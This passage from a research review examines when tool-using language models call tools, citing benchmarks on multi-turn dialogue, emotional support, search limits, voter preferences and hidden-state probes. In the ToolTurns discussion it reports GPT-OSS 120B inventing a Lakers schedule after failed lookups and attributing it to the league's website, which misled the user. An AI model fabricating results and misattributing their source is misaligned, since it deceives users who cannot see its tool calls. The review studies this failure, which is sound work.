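ToolDial's dialogues are recorded, so the tested model always continues from a correct conversation, even after it has made a mistake. In a live conversation, the mistake stays in the history. For the three-request dialogues of *ToolTurns*, Gholami and colleagues had the simulated user base each follow-up on the conversation so far. The table gives the percentage of requests at each position that the judge counted as fully met, and the percentage of dialogues in which the assistant met all three.

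| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 37.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 67.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 65.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 26.0 |
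| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 24.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 did best. It met 69.6% of all requests, but met all three requests in a dialogue just 39.8% of the time. If its successes were independent, that figure would be about 34%, so successes tend to cluster within dialogues. Some problems may be harder than others, or a model that finds the right tool early may keep using it well.

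Every model did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request, but this doesn't prove that the history caused the drop. The simulated user wrote the follow-ups to explore something new, so they may have been harder than the first request. GPT-OSS 120B's results are also harder to interpret because it wrote an answer in the wrong format in 56.1% of its dialogues. This left the request open, so the judge could grade its answer to a later question instead.

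The judge was also given only the tool results from the current request. In one dialogue, Gemma 4 looked up a user's digital wallet and correctly reported two balances. When the user asked for a breakdown, a new lookup returned an empty list, and the model repeated the earlier balances. The judge labeled them fabricated because it didn't have the first lookup. The model should have mentioned that the two lookups disagreed, but it had not made the figures up. A judge like this can mark a model down for reusing an earlier result, which is often the right way to avoid a needless call.

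Words such as "fabricated" appear in the judge's reasons for 7.3% of failed first requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. Missing evidence from earlier turns could explain the increase, but so could models inventing more as the conversation goes on. Gholami and colleagues have not measured how much of the drop comes from the missing evidence.

Models sometimes invent details that later turns build on. In another dialogue, a user asked about a "big game", and GPT-OSS 120B asked which sport they meant. After 14 lookups failed to produce a schedule for the Los Angeles Lakers, the model made one up and attributed it to the league's website. The user, who couldn't see the lookups, believed the dates, and both follow-ups were about a game on an invented date. The model was right to ask for clarification and to call the tool, but it claimed more than the results contained. The pass-or-fail score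 doesn't separate those sound decisions from the false claim.

### What simulated users leave out

*ToolTurns* uses a language model as the user and gives it a hidden list of details to reveal when asked. This simulated user sometimes makes things up. When GPT-4o-mini gave up on finding the Lakers' first home game, the simulated user said it had checked the team's website and supplied a date and an opponent, neither of which had appeared in the dialogue. The rest of the conversation relied on that date and opponent.

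A judge model also gave Gholami and colleagues' simulated users a higher quality score (0.851 out of 1) than the users in a set of human-written dialogues (0.772). The simulated conversations were longer, and this judge tends to give longer conversations higher scores, so the gap is not evidence that the simulated users were more realistic.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ²-Bench. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real people, and the simulated users also rated the agents more favourably.

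This matters especially for follow-ups. Real visitors write "And Saturday?", change the subject halfway through a message or complain without saying what went wrong. It is hardest to tell whether a call is needed on these turns, and tests with cooperative simulated users probably contain too few of them.

With a fixed history, researchers don't need a simulated user and can change one thing, such as the time that has passed or a single failed call, while keeping the rest the same. But the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own last reply. In a live simulation it does, but each model ends up in a different conversation, so score differences may come partly from the requests each one happened to receive.

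## How often a model calls and how good its replies are

Suppose two library assistants receive the same ten messages, and each calls a tool for four of them. Only four of the messages, about opening hours and books on the shelf, need a call. The careful assistant makes those four calls and answers the rest from memory. The careless assistant guesses the answers to those four and calls a tool for four that don't need it, such as the one about the Dewey system. Assume that every guess is wrong and that needless calls do no harm.

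| Assistant | Call rate | Right, turns with a call | Right, turns without a call | Right, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40% | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Careless | 40% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 10 |

The link between call rate and accuracy is a simple identity, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, use to analyse their results:

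accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

Here c is the call rate, a₁ is the accuracy in turns with a call, and a₀ is the accuracy in turns without one. The difference a₁ − a₀ compares accuracy on different messages, so it does not measure the value of a call. It is 0.67 for the careless assistant, whose calls never helped, and 0 for the careful assistant, whose calls all did. A developer who sorted the logs by whether a turn had a call would wrongly conclude that only the careless assistant's calls helped.

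Whether accuracy follows the call rate also depends on what the tool returns. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six downloadable models on single questions in five subjects, using five wordings of the instructions. Some models called much more often under one wording than another. On questions about molecules, the tool returned the answer, and models were right at least 97% of the time when they called it, so accuracy rose almost in step with the call rate. On questions about financial tables, the tools returned figures that the model still had to combine, and changes in call rate explained almost none of the shifts in accuracy. All six models scored lower on these questions with the tools than when they reasoned without them.

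### Emotional-support conversations

The closest measurement in open conversation is *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models as emotional-support assistants. Each of the 81 scenarios describes a person in distress, for instance over a breakup or burnout, and includes a time and place that the model can look up. The model has 31 tools, covering location, maps, weather, news, Wikipedia, music and Reddit, and its instructions encourage it to use them.

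A language model plays the user for up to 15 turns. Some simulated users are action-oriented and cope by acting, while others are emotion-oriented and want understanding before they will accept advice. A judge model scores the whole conversation on its variety, fluency, how human it sounds, how good the suggestions are, and whether the user takes them up. Quality is the average of these scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

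Another model checks each reply for factual content such as places, times and events. A claim counts as hallucinated if it can't be traced to something the user said or a tool returned. The hallucination rate is the share of replies with factual content that include at least one hallucinated claim.

The table lists the models in order of their quality without tools. The last two columns show how many points of quality each model gained or lost with tools, by type of user.

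| Model | Quality, no tools | Quality, tools | Hallucination rate, no tools (%) | Hallucination rate, tools (%) | Change, action-oriented | Change, emotion-oriented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.7 | 77.5 | 64.9 | 21.0 | +10.6 | +11.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.9 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 31.4 | +13.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen-plus | 72.7 | 78.1 | 68.8 | 34.9 | +12.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.4 | 79.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 | +8.0 | +1.2 |
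| GPT-4o-mini | 76.7 | 81.1 | 25.0 | 18.4 | +5.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.8 | 76.4 | 21.8 | 12.5 | +1.9 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 77.1 | 78.7 | 62.5 | 57.6 | +4.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.4 | 77.8 | 11.4 | 7.2 | +1.7 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 80.2 | 81.2 | 14.5 | 11.7 | +2.7 | −0.6 |

Tools lowered the hallucination rate of all nine models, and the rate generally fell more for models that made more calls. But Sui and colleagues report that the stronger models gained substantially with relatively few calls, that middling models needed many more calls for similar gains, and that weak models called rarely and gained little. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers class as middling, gained the most in quality.

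Part of the link between calls and hallucination probably comes from differences in the models' hallucination rates without tools. The three models whose rates fell by more than 30 points had the three highest rates to begin with. Qwen3-8B started at 11.4%, so its rate could not have fallen by more than 11.4 points however many calls it made. With only nine models, it is hard to separate the effect of calling from the effect of the starting rate.

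The hallucination measure also favours calling tools. If the assistant correctly names a nearby park from memory, the claim counts as hallucinated because nothing in the conversation supports it. If it looks the park up first, the same claim counts as grounded. The quality score partly depends on the hallucination rate, because the simulated user expresses doubt whenever the checker detects a hallucination. A model that hallucinates less therefore faces less doubt, which should raise its score for getting suggestions accepted.

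People agreed with the automatic measures fairly well. On a sample of 150 conversations, their quality scores correlated at 0.74 with the judge's, and they confirmed 89% of the hallucinations the checker flagged in a sample of replies.

The effect of tools also varied by type of user, which the averages don't show. Tools improved every model's replies to action-oriented users, but five of the nine models did worse with emotion-oriented users, by at most 2.8 points. Qwen-plus gained 12.5 points with action-oriented users and lost 1.7 with emotion-oriented users, for an overall gain of 5.4. Sui and colleagues suggest that weaker models push tool-based suggestions on people who mainly want to be heard. The strong models almost never called a tool in conversations with emotion-oriented users.

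### Raising the limit on searches

Comparing different models can't show what would happen if one model called more. Xie and colleagues tested this by varying how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make on each of their 1,188 single questions, half of them unanswerable. In the table, accuracy is the average of the share of answerable questions the model got right and the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstained.

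| Most searches allowed | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4 | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9 | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9 | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7 | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.8 | 7,666 |
| 19 | 60.1 | 9,120 |

Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from the first few searches. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 62.5% without search to a peak at about seven searches, then levelled off at around 74%. The rate of correct abstention fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with a limit of 19 searches.

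The overall curve looks flat partly because half of the questions are unanswerable. If only one in ten were, the same results would give an accuracy of 61.5% without search and 71.1% with a limit of 19, a gain of nearly ten points instead of under three.

Tokens per correct answer is the same measure of token use that the researchers applied to conversations. It counts a token read as a quarter of a token written and a search as 500 tokens. The total includes questions the model gets wrong, and a correct abstention counts as a correct answer. If a model writes 400 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches twice, the question uses 400 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,400 tokens. If the model gets three out of four such questions right, it uses 2,400 / 0.75 = 3,200 tokens per correct answer.

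The weights are meant to reflect prices. With GPT-4o-mini, reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, which gives the weight for reading. The weight for searches is harder to justify. Xie and colleagues cite prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million tokens written. At those prices, one search costs as much as writing about 8,300 tokens, but the measure counts it as 500, so it greatly understates the cost of searching.

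The curve's level is also uncertain, so its shape is more informative than its exact figures. Elsewhere in the paper, o4-mini uses about 1,020 tokens per correct answer with up to ten searches, far fewer than the curve shows for similar limits.

Comparing systems by tokens used per correct answer can also favor one that answers wrongly where another would decline to answer. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) gave 12 search systems documents written by a language model and controlled how many looked trustworthy, how many were relevant and how many were true. When one of these qualities was entirely missing, a small system called AutoRefine used 3,800 tokens per correct answer, while GPT-5-nano, at low reasoning effort, used 6,800. But AutoRefine got 28% of the questions right and gave wrong or malformed answers to nearly all the rest. GPT-5-nano got 36% right and gave wrong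 or malformed answers to only about 17%. On the remaining questions, it declined to answer or ran out of searches.

The best number of searches also depends on the question. *AutoSearch* (2026) made a small Qwen model search a fixed number of times and found that one search was nearly enough for simple factual questions, while accuracy on questions that combine several facts peaked at about three searches and then fell. Xie and colleagues add that how much searching is acceptable depends on the use, since a model should stop searching much sooner in a casual chat than in a medical diagnosis.

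### "More calls mean better-grounded replies"

The results on hallucination seem to support a simple argument.

1. A reply is grounded if its claims come from the user or from a tool result.
2. Each call adds another result to the conversation.
3. The more results a model has, the more of its claims come from them.
4. So a model that calls more gives better-grounded replies.

The argument fails at premise 3. A new result may be irrelevant, or the model may read it and still add claims that the result doesn't support. With tools, Qwen-plus included facts in 80% of its replies to emotion-oriented users, up from 65% without them. It also grounded more of its facts when it had them, but half of its replies with factual content still contained a claim that nothing in the conversation supported.

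A model's further searches can also be based on a mistaken idea. *NoteVQA* (2026) tested a large Qwen model on 252 questions about images, first by reasoning alone and then with search. Search corrected 33 wrong answers but made 28 right answers wrong, so the number of correct answers rose only from 90 to 95. The model averaged 6.91 searches on the questions where search helped and 7.11 where it hurt, and the number of searches was almost useless for telling the two groups apart.

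A well-grounded reply can be wrong. In one condition of the experiment by Rousseau and colleagues, every relevant document contained false information. GPT-5-mini, at medium effort, still correctly answered 60% of the questions in a Wikipedia-based set, apparently from memory. By premise 1, those correct answers were ungrounded, and a model that repeated the documents would have been grounded and wrong. The conclusion that more calls mean better replies therefore also requires the premise that the sources are accurate.

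### "Fewer calls mean better replies"

The opposite argument also starts from a sound observation.

1. A needless call costs time and money, and can spoil a reply that would have been right.
2. When several agents answer the same question, the agents that get it right make fewer searches.
3. An agent that made fewer searches would therefore get more questions right.
4. So fewer calls mean better replies.

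Premise 1 is well supported. In *To Call or Not to Call*, for example, searches made already complete replies worse. Premise 2 held in at least one large comparison. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on 830 questions that take many searches. On questions where the agents disagreed, those that answered correctly made an average of 14 fewer searches. Because this compares agents on the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the gap.

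Premise 3 is wrong because it treats a symptom as a cause. Agents keep looking until they find the evidence. On the 366 questions where only some agents retrieved the relevant evidence, those agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. Stopping the others earlier would have saved money but not given them the evidence.

Ability can also produce the pattern in premise 2. A stronger agent writes better queries, so it needs fewer searches and gets more answers right. Making a weak agent search less would not give it better queries or the evidence that comes from them.

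The experiment with generated documents shows the effect of bad sources more directly, because the systems and questions stayed the same. When the documents went from fully reliable to lacking one quality, average token use per question, counting each search as 500 tokens, rose from 10,900 to 20,500, and the share of correct answers fell from 66% to 30%. Because the bad results caused both changes, the extra searching would look harmful to anyone who saw only the logs. Token use rose 3.5-fold for GPT-5-nano at medium effort but hardly at all for AutoRefine.

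Counting exchanges with the user is no more informative than counting tool calls. *Claw-Eval* (2026) simulated 38 professional consultations in which the user reveals important details gradually. Across 13 models, the average number of rounds of dialogue had almost no correlation with success (0.07), while a score for how well the model targeted and ordered its questions had a correlation of 0.87. The question score comes from the same conversations as the success rate, though, so a conversation that went well may have made the questions look better.

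### What people and judges reward

Researchers can also measure quality by asking the people having the conversation. In spring 2025, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes for *Search Arena* (2025), using a public website where two anonymous models with web search reply side by side and the user can vote for the better one. About 22% of the conversations had more than one turn, usually because the user asked for clarification or followed up, and only 19% of the messages were simple requests for a fact.

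To test the value of search, the researchers also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without it. On a general chat site, the two versions competed against each other, and the replies showed no citations. On the search site, the version without search competed against search models from Google and other companies.

| Site | Votes | Preferred the model with search | Preferred the model without | Tie |
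|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 544 | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Search | 315 | 40% | 29% | 31% |

The small difference in general chat could easily be chance. It combines a clear preference for search on factual questions with a weaker preference, based on thin evidence, for the version without search on tasks such as rewriting a text. On the search site, voters favoured the models with search, but that comparison mixes the effect of search with other differences between the models. Users there also expected a search engine and could see the citations. Neither test shows how often a model should search, because the researchers compared having the tool with not having it.

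Miroyan and colleagues then estimated which features of a reply predicted votes. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts the winner from the difference in strength. To this they added the differences between the two replies in features such as length. A positive coefficient means that replies with more of a feature tended to win.

| Feature of the reply | Coefficient |
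|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Claims with a citation that supports them | 0.29 |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 |

For the last two rows, a language model compared each claim with the cited page in a sample of about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as well as supporting ones. These are correlations, so voters may have liked something else about the replies that cited more. But few people open every link, and a model that calls more has more pages to cite. If voters reward citations simply for being there, a preference score can rise with the number of searches even when the searches don't improve the replies.

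However, replies don't always win because they draw on more material. Models that reasoned before replying generally did better, although they cited fewer sources than similar models that didn't reason. In their reasoning, they filtered out irrelevant pages. Giving one Perplexity search model more search material raised its win rate from 57.6% to 63.9%, but a similar change made no clear difference for GPT-4o.

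Replacing the voters with language-model judges changes the bias but doesn't remove it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined four judge models that compared replies to research questions. All four preferred replies with more diverse citations, and more strongly than people did. But a higher total number of citations made two of the judges less likely to choose a reply, by 2.1 points for a Llama model and 12.8 for Skywork, and had no clear effect on the other two. The judges couldn't open the cited pages, so they couldn't check whether a citation supported the claim.

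A judge can also reward few calls because it was instructed to. In the three-request dialogues of Gholami and colleagues, using few calls and turns makes up a fifth of the quality score, and it accounts for more of the difference between models than any other part. The nine models' rankings by quality and by requests fulfilled had a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order.

GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest calls and narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.8 for quality, partly because the quality score includes economy. Without economy, and with the other four parts keeping their relative weights, Claude Opus 4.8 leads by 0.860 to 0.847. GPT-5.4-mini still comes second, so the judge must also have liked other things about its dialogues.

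## Whether models know when they need a tool

The careful and the careless library assistant made the same number of calls and differed only in which messages they made them for. To choose well, a model needs some estimate, before it replies, of its chance of being right without the tool. A model that uses a calculator for a sum it can do alone may have a poor estimate, or a good one that has little effect on what it writes. Researchers have argued for each explanation, and the remedy depends on which is right. Their experiments all use single requests, so the evidence doesn't yet extend to conversations with several turns.

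### Calls that do not track ability

Zeng and colleagues found that models call Python about as often on easy maths problems as on hard ones. They think models misjudge their knowledge boundary, the line between what a model can reliably answer by itself and what it can't. To locate that line, they had eight models answer nearly 1,400 maths problems without tools, 1,024 times each. The share of right answers estimates p₀, the chance that the model is right without a call. They then offered the model a Python interpreter, ran each problem eight more times and counted the calls.

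With this many tries, the estimate is precise. If a model is right half the time, its measured success rate is typically off by about 18 percentage points after eight tries, but by less than 2 after 1,024. Chance therefore has little effect here, though it exaggerated the gains and losses in the same paper's comparison of easy and hard problems.

The number of calls per problem stayed roughly level as p₀ rose, whereas it would have fallen if models had called the tool when they needed it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved more than 90% of the time unaided, but both it and Gemini 3 Pro often made none on problems that they solved less than 20% of the time. Python helped Qwen3-8B most where p₀ was between 0.2 and 0.4, and hurt it where p₀ was above about 0.8. Three of the weaker models did worse with Python at every level of p₀, so they would have done best never to call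 it.

The curve is least certain at its lower end, because most of the problems were easy for these models. In the paper's eight-try test, Qwen3-8B failed most of its tries on only 72 problems. The number of calls is also less certain than the shape of the curve. Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.56 calls on the easy problems in that test.

A flat curve doesn't prove that the models misjudged anything. Under the rule p₁ − p₀ > c, a model with c = 0 should call whenever the tool raises its chance of success at all. It could know p₀ exactly and still call Python for nearly every sum. Zeng and colleagues make this point, and blame training that scores only the final answer. The calls that models skipped on hard problems are better evidence of misjudgement, since a model with c = 0 that knew it would probably fail should have tried the tool.

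### Tasks with a known need

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, argue for the other explanation, that the model has the information but doesn't act on it. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 kinds of task, which they call environments. Each has simulated tools and answers that a program can check. The environments cover three reasons for needing a tool.

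| Why a model might need the tool | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| The computation is too large | 20 + 20 | Multiply an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one |
| The model lacks the knowledge | What is the capital of France? | What year was the Accord of Velmorath signed? (an invented event) |
| There are too many steps to follow reliably | What does the code print(2+3) output? | Find the first free hour around 15 meetings |

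Fifteen of the environments have a single task, and the other three have a chain of three tasks, in which each task after the first needs the previous answer. Without tools, six models from the Qwen3 and Llama families solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

On the 2,250 single-step test tasks, the models averaged between 0.9 and 1.9 calls per task with neutral instructions. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of the easy tasks unaided. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the same tasks. Many of these were probably warranted, since it could solve only 37% of the easy tasks unaided, but Sun and colleagues count all 864 as overuse too.

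### Asking for fewer calls

The researchers tried five wordings of the instructions on tool use. Qwen3-32B made 2,559 calls when tool use was mandatory, 2,404 with the neutral wording, 2,394 when told to call only if necessary, 1,912 when told that tools were expensive, and 451 when told not to use any. Telling the model to call only if necessary made almost no difference compared with the neutral wording.

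Sun and colleagues compared the wordings by how many right answers each one lost for every 100 calls it saved, relative to the neutral wording. The table gives averages over the six models. In the rows marked "reason first", the model had to work out, before acting, whether it could solve the task directly.

| Instruction | Lost per 100 calls saved, easy | Medium | Hard | Calls saved per task, overall | Accuracy lost, overall (points) |
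|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if necessary | 3.5 | 17.9 | 44.4 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Expensive, use sparingly | 11.3 | 16.9 | 31.5 | 0.46 | 8.4 |
| Do not use tools | 25.2 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 0.71 | 28.7 |
| Reason first, only if necessary | 8.5 | 19.7 | 32.9 | 0.82 | 15.8 |
| Reason first, use sparingly | 8.8 | 19.1 | 34.7 | 1.00 | 19.7 |
| Reason first, do not use tools | 10.5 | 20.9 | 39.1 | 1.08 | 24.2 |

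With a penalty of 0.15 per call (15 in the table), asking the model to use tools sparingly is worthwhile on the easy tasks but not on the others. A developer can't limit the request to easy tasks, because users' messages aren't labelled by difficulty.

Reasoning first worked better for some models than it did on average. With the neutral wording, it cut Qwen3-14B's calls from 2,211 to 1,589 and its accuracy only from 93.7% to 92.0%, which is about 6 right answers lost per 100 calls saved. But the two Llama models wrote that they were going to call a tool and then never produced a valid call. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 83.1% to 47.9%. These two drops account for much of the loss in the lower half of the table.

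### Reading need from the hidden state

Sun and colleagues then looked inside the models for signs that a tool was needed. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, in four steps.

1. The model answers each of 900 training tasks without tools. If it gets the answer wrong, the task counts as needing a tool.
2. The model reads the task. Before it writes anything, the researchers record its hidden state at the last token, from every layer.
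3. They fit a logistic regression, which adds up those numbers with suitable weights and turns the sum into a probability that the task needs a tool.
4. They test the probe on the 2,250 new tasks.

The probes reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the model. This is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that the model fails unaided than to one that it solves. A value of 0.5 is guessing, and 0.95 means that the probe ranks 19 out of 20 such pairs correctly. AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate, or how good the decisions are at any particular cut-off. With a single cut-off, the probes classified 85% to 89% of tasks correctly.

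The researchers' method, Probe&Prefill, uses this reading to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probability that a tool is needed is below a threshold, the reply begins with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it begins with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from that sentence and can still depart from it. Reading the probe adds less than a millisecond.

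With the threshold at 0.5, the method cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average. It lost 1.6 right answers per 100 calls saved on easy tasks, 6.2 on medium ones and 3.4 on hard ones, far fewer than any of the wordings in the table above. Results for individual models varied widely around these averages.

| Model | AUROC | Neutral wording: accuracy (%) | Calls per task | Probe&Prefill: accuracy (%) | Calls per task |
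|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 88.2 | 1.20 | 88.3 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 89.2 | 0.94 | 88.5 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 93.7 | 0.98 | 92.4 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 94.1 | 1.07 | 90.1 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 79.5 | 1.65 | 69.7 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 83.1 | 1.95 | 88.3 | 1.28 |

The average loss of 1.7 points includes a loss of almost ten points for one Llama model and a gain of five for the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, a plain request to use tools sparingly worked better, cutting calls by 23% and raising accuracy by 2 points. For Qwen3-14B, the same request lowered accuracy by 16 points, while Probe&Prefill cut nearly as many calls and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

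The method also lets a developer choose how many calls to allow. Raising the threshold makes the software predict a need for a tool less often. For Qwen3-4B, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced calls per task from 0.76 to 0.46 and accuracy from 90.4% to 84.8%. The method can also add calls when a model makes too few. On the 450 chained tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made 985 calls and solved 62.4% without the probe, and made 1,789 calls and solved 80.3% with it.

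Sun and colleagues also tested Probe&Prefill with Qwen3-4B and a search engine on six sets of factual questions. Searches fell most on a set of 250 questions that combine two facts, dropping 56%, from 670 to 297, while accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. But the instruction that made tool use mandatory cut searches on these questions almost as much, to 312, with accuracy at 36.0%, and it couldn't have helped the model recognize which questions needed no search. With the neutral wording, the model averaged 2.7 searches per question, so most of the reduction probably came from fewer repeated searches.

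### Need is easier to predict than benefit

*To Call or Not to Call*, which compares seven models with and without tools, also describes small neural networks trained on the last layer's hidden state at the final token. One was trained to predict whether a model needed the tool for a given request, and others to predict whether a call would bring a benefit.

For most of the six downloadable models, the need estimator was more accurate than asking the model whether it needed help, and the gain was largest for small models. The researchers then used the estimator to decide when to call a tool. The table shows the score for three of the models, with the call rate in brackets.

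| Task | Model | Model's own choice | Need estimator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph about a name (web search) | gpt-oss-120B | 0.72 (30%) | 0.76 (72%) |
| | Mistral 24B | 0.70 (0%) | 0.79 (73%) |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 (92%) | 0.79 (89%) |
| Word problems, large numbers (calculator) | gpt-oss-120B | 0.65 (31%) | 0.67 (27%) |
| | Mistral 24B | 0.51 (5%) | 0.43 (43%) |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 (94%) | 0.59 (29%) |

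Mistral's model never searched on its own, and the estimator corrected much of this problem. On the word problems, the estimator made the same model worse, and the model scored lower the more often it had to use the calculator. So it needed help on these problems that the calculator didn't provide.

The researchers also limited the number of calls. When a model could search for at most 40% of the names, ranking them by predicted need raised the score by up to 0.05. For the models that did search by themselves, part of the gain comes from a weak baseline. Their own calls counted in the order they made them until the allowance ran out, and almost any sensible ranking should do better than that.

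The benefit estimators produced only small, inconsistent improvements. Adding a description of the tool to their input didn't reliably help, because a description doesn't show what the tool will return.

A better estimator of benefit may still be possible, because this study used only the last layer. Sun and colleagues found that last-layer probes of need were weaker than probes that read every layer (0.89 against 0.95 for Qwen3-4B). In When2Tool, the simulated tools return correct answers, so a model that needs a tool will usually gain from calling it. When2Tool is therefore a poor guide to how well a need probe would work with an unreliable search engine.

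### From a readable signal to knowledge

The title of the When2Tool paper says that agents already know when to call tools. The argument for this has four steps.

1. Before a model writes anything, a probe can predict from its hidden state whether it will fail without the tool.
2. So the model has information about its own need.
3. The model still calls tools for tasks that it can do alone.
4. So the model over-calls because it doesn't use information that it has.

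Step 1 depends on the labels, which came from forced answers without tools. If a model solves a task half the time, luck determines which label the task gets. This noise makes a probe look worse than it is, so it doesn't undermine the result. A more serious limit is that the label records only that the model failed without tools. A probe trained on such labels would have sent Mistral's model to the calculator too.

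The move to step 2 is less secure, because the probe may be detecting the difficulty of the question. A person who had never seen the model could predict that it would fail to multiply two twelve-digit numbers. The AUROC stays between 0.83 and 0.96 within each difficulty level (easy, medium and hard), which suggests that the probe detects more than the level. But each level mixes 15 kinds of task, and a probe could do well by learning that models fail at computing hashes and succeed at naming capitals.

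Sun and colleagues tested this objection by training another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one threshold, steering Qwen3-4B with this probe gave 85.5% accuracy with 0.64 calls per task. The probe trained on the model's own failures reached 88.5% with 0.58 calls. So training on the model's own failures adds something, although the difficulty probe does nearly as well. They acknowledge that they have not shown the failure-trained probe to be independent of surface signs of difficulty. The comparison also favours that probe because it had 900 training examples, while the difficulty probe had 600.

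Ordinary questions carry fewer such signs, and the signal is weaker on them. On the six sets of factual questions, the When2Tool probe had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80, and probes trained on each set had 0.64 to 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the same model on When2Tool. Comparison with a classifier that saw only the text of each question would show how much of this weaker signal comes from the model rather than the question.

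Step 4 requires that the model could use the signal but doesn't. A working probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information, which may have no influence on the next word. To show influence, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the calls change. Gong and colleagues did this with the difference between "write" and "discuss" requests, but Sun and colleagues only read the need signal. A program outside the model then turned it into a sentence, which steered the model. Probe&Prefill would work just as well with an accurate estimate from any other source, so its success is evidence that the estimate is useful, not that the model knows when it needs a tool.

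### How the two explanations fit together

Zeng and colleagues inferred models' beliefs from their behavior and did not measure any estimate inside the model. Their result is therefore compatible with a hidden state that holds a fair estimate of whether a tool is needed. The explanations conflict only if misjudging the boundary means the model lacks that information, which the probes make unlikely for the Qwen3 and Llama models tested.

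Asking a model directly whether it needs a tool helps show where the information is lost. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability it gave to "No" to choose the opening sentence. At about 0.76 calls per task, this gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe. Using the model's initial probability of starting a call instead, which is how Chen and colleagues compared models' inclination to call, gave 85.6%.

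So what the model says about itself reflects some of the information, and its first move towards a call reflects somewhat less. Its actual calls can depart even further from the need it states. In *To Call or Not to Call*, gpt-oss-120B mostly called a tool when it had said that it needed help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying that it didn't, and Llama 3.2 3B's calls had little to do with its statements.

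The explanations suggest different kinds of training. If a model can't tell which questions it can answer without a tool, training has to teach it, with examples chosen from what that model gets right and wrong. Zeng and colleagues did this with preference pairs, and it reduced calls. If the model already has this information but doesn't use it when deciding whether to call, a modest number of examples might be enough to teach it to do so. If a model calls tools because nothing penalizes calls, more accurate self-knowledge won't reduce its calls until training penalizes them.

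Sun and colleagues tested whether a few examples are enough to teach a model when to call a tool. They fine-tuned three models on the same 900 tasks, using direct answers where the model had solved the task without tools and complete tool-using replies where it had failed. Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points, but only Qwen3-1.7B made noticeably fewer calls, with a drop of 18%.

Qwen3-4B could solve about half of the training tasks without help, so a model that had learned to call a tool only when needed should have made about half a call per task. It made 0.95, slightly more than before training, and 1.00 after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples. A simple probe trained on the same examples learned to predict when the model needed a tool, but the model did not learn to limit its calls to those cases. Sun and colleagues caution that other training methods might succeed.

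### What developers' guides recommend

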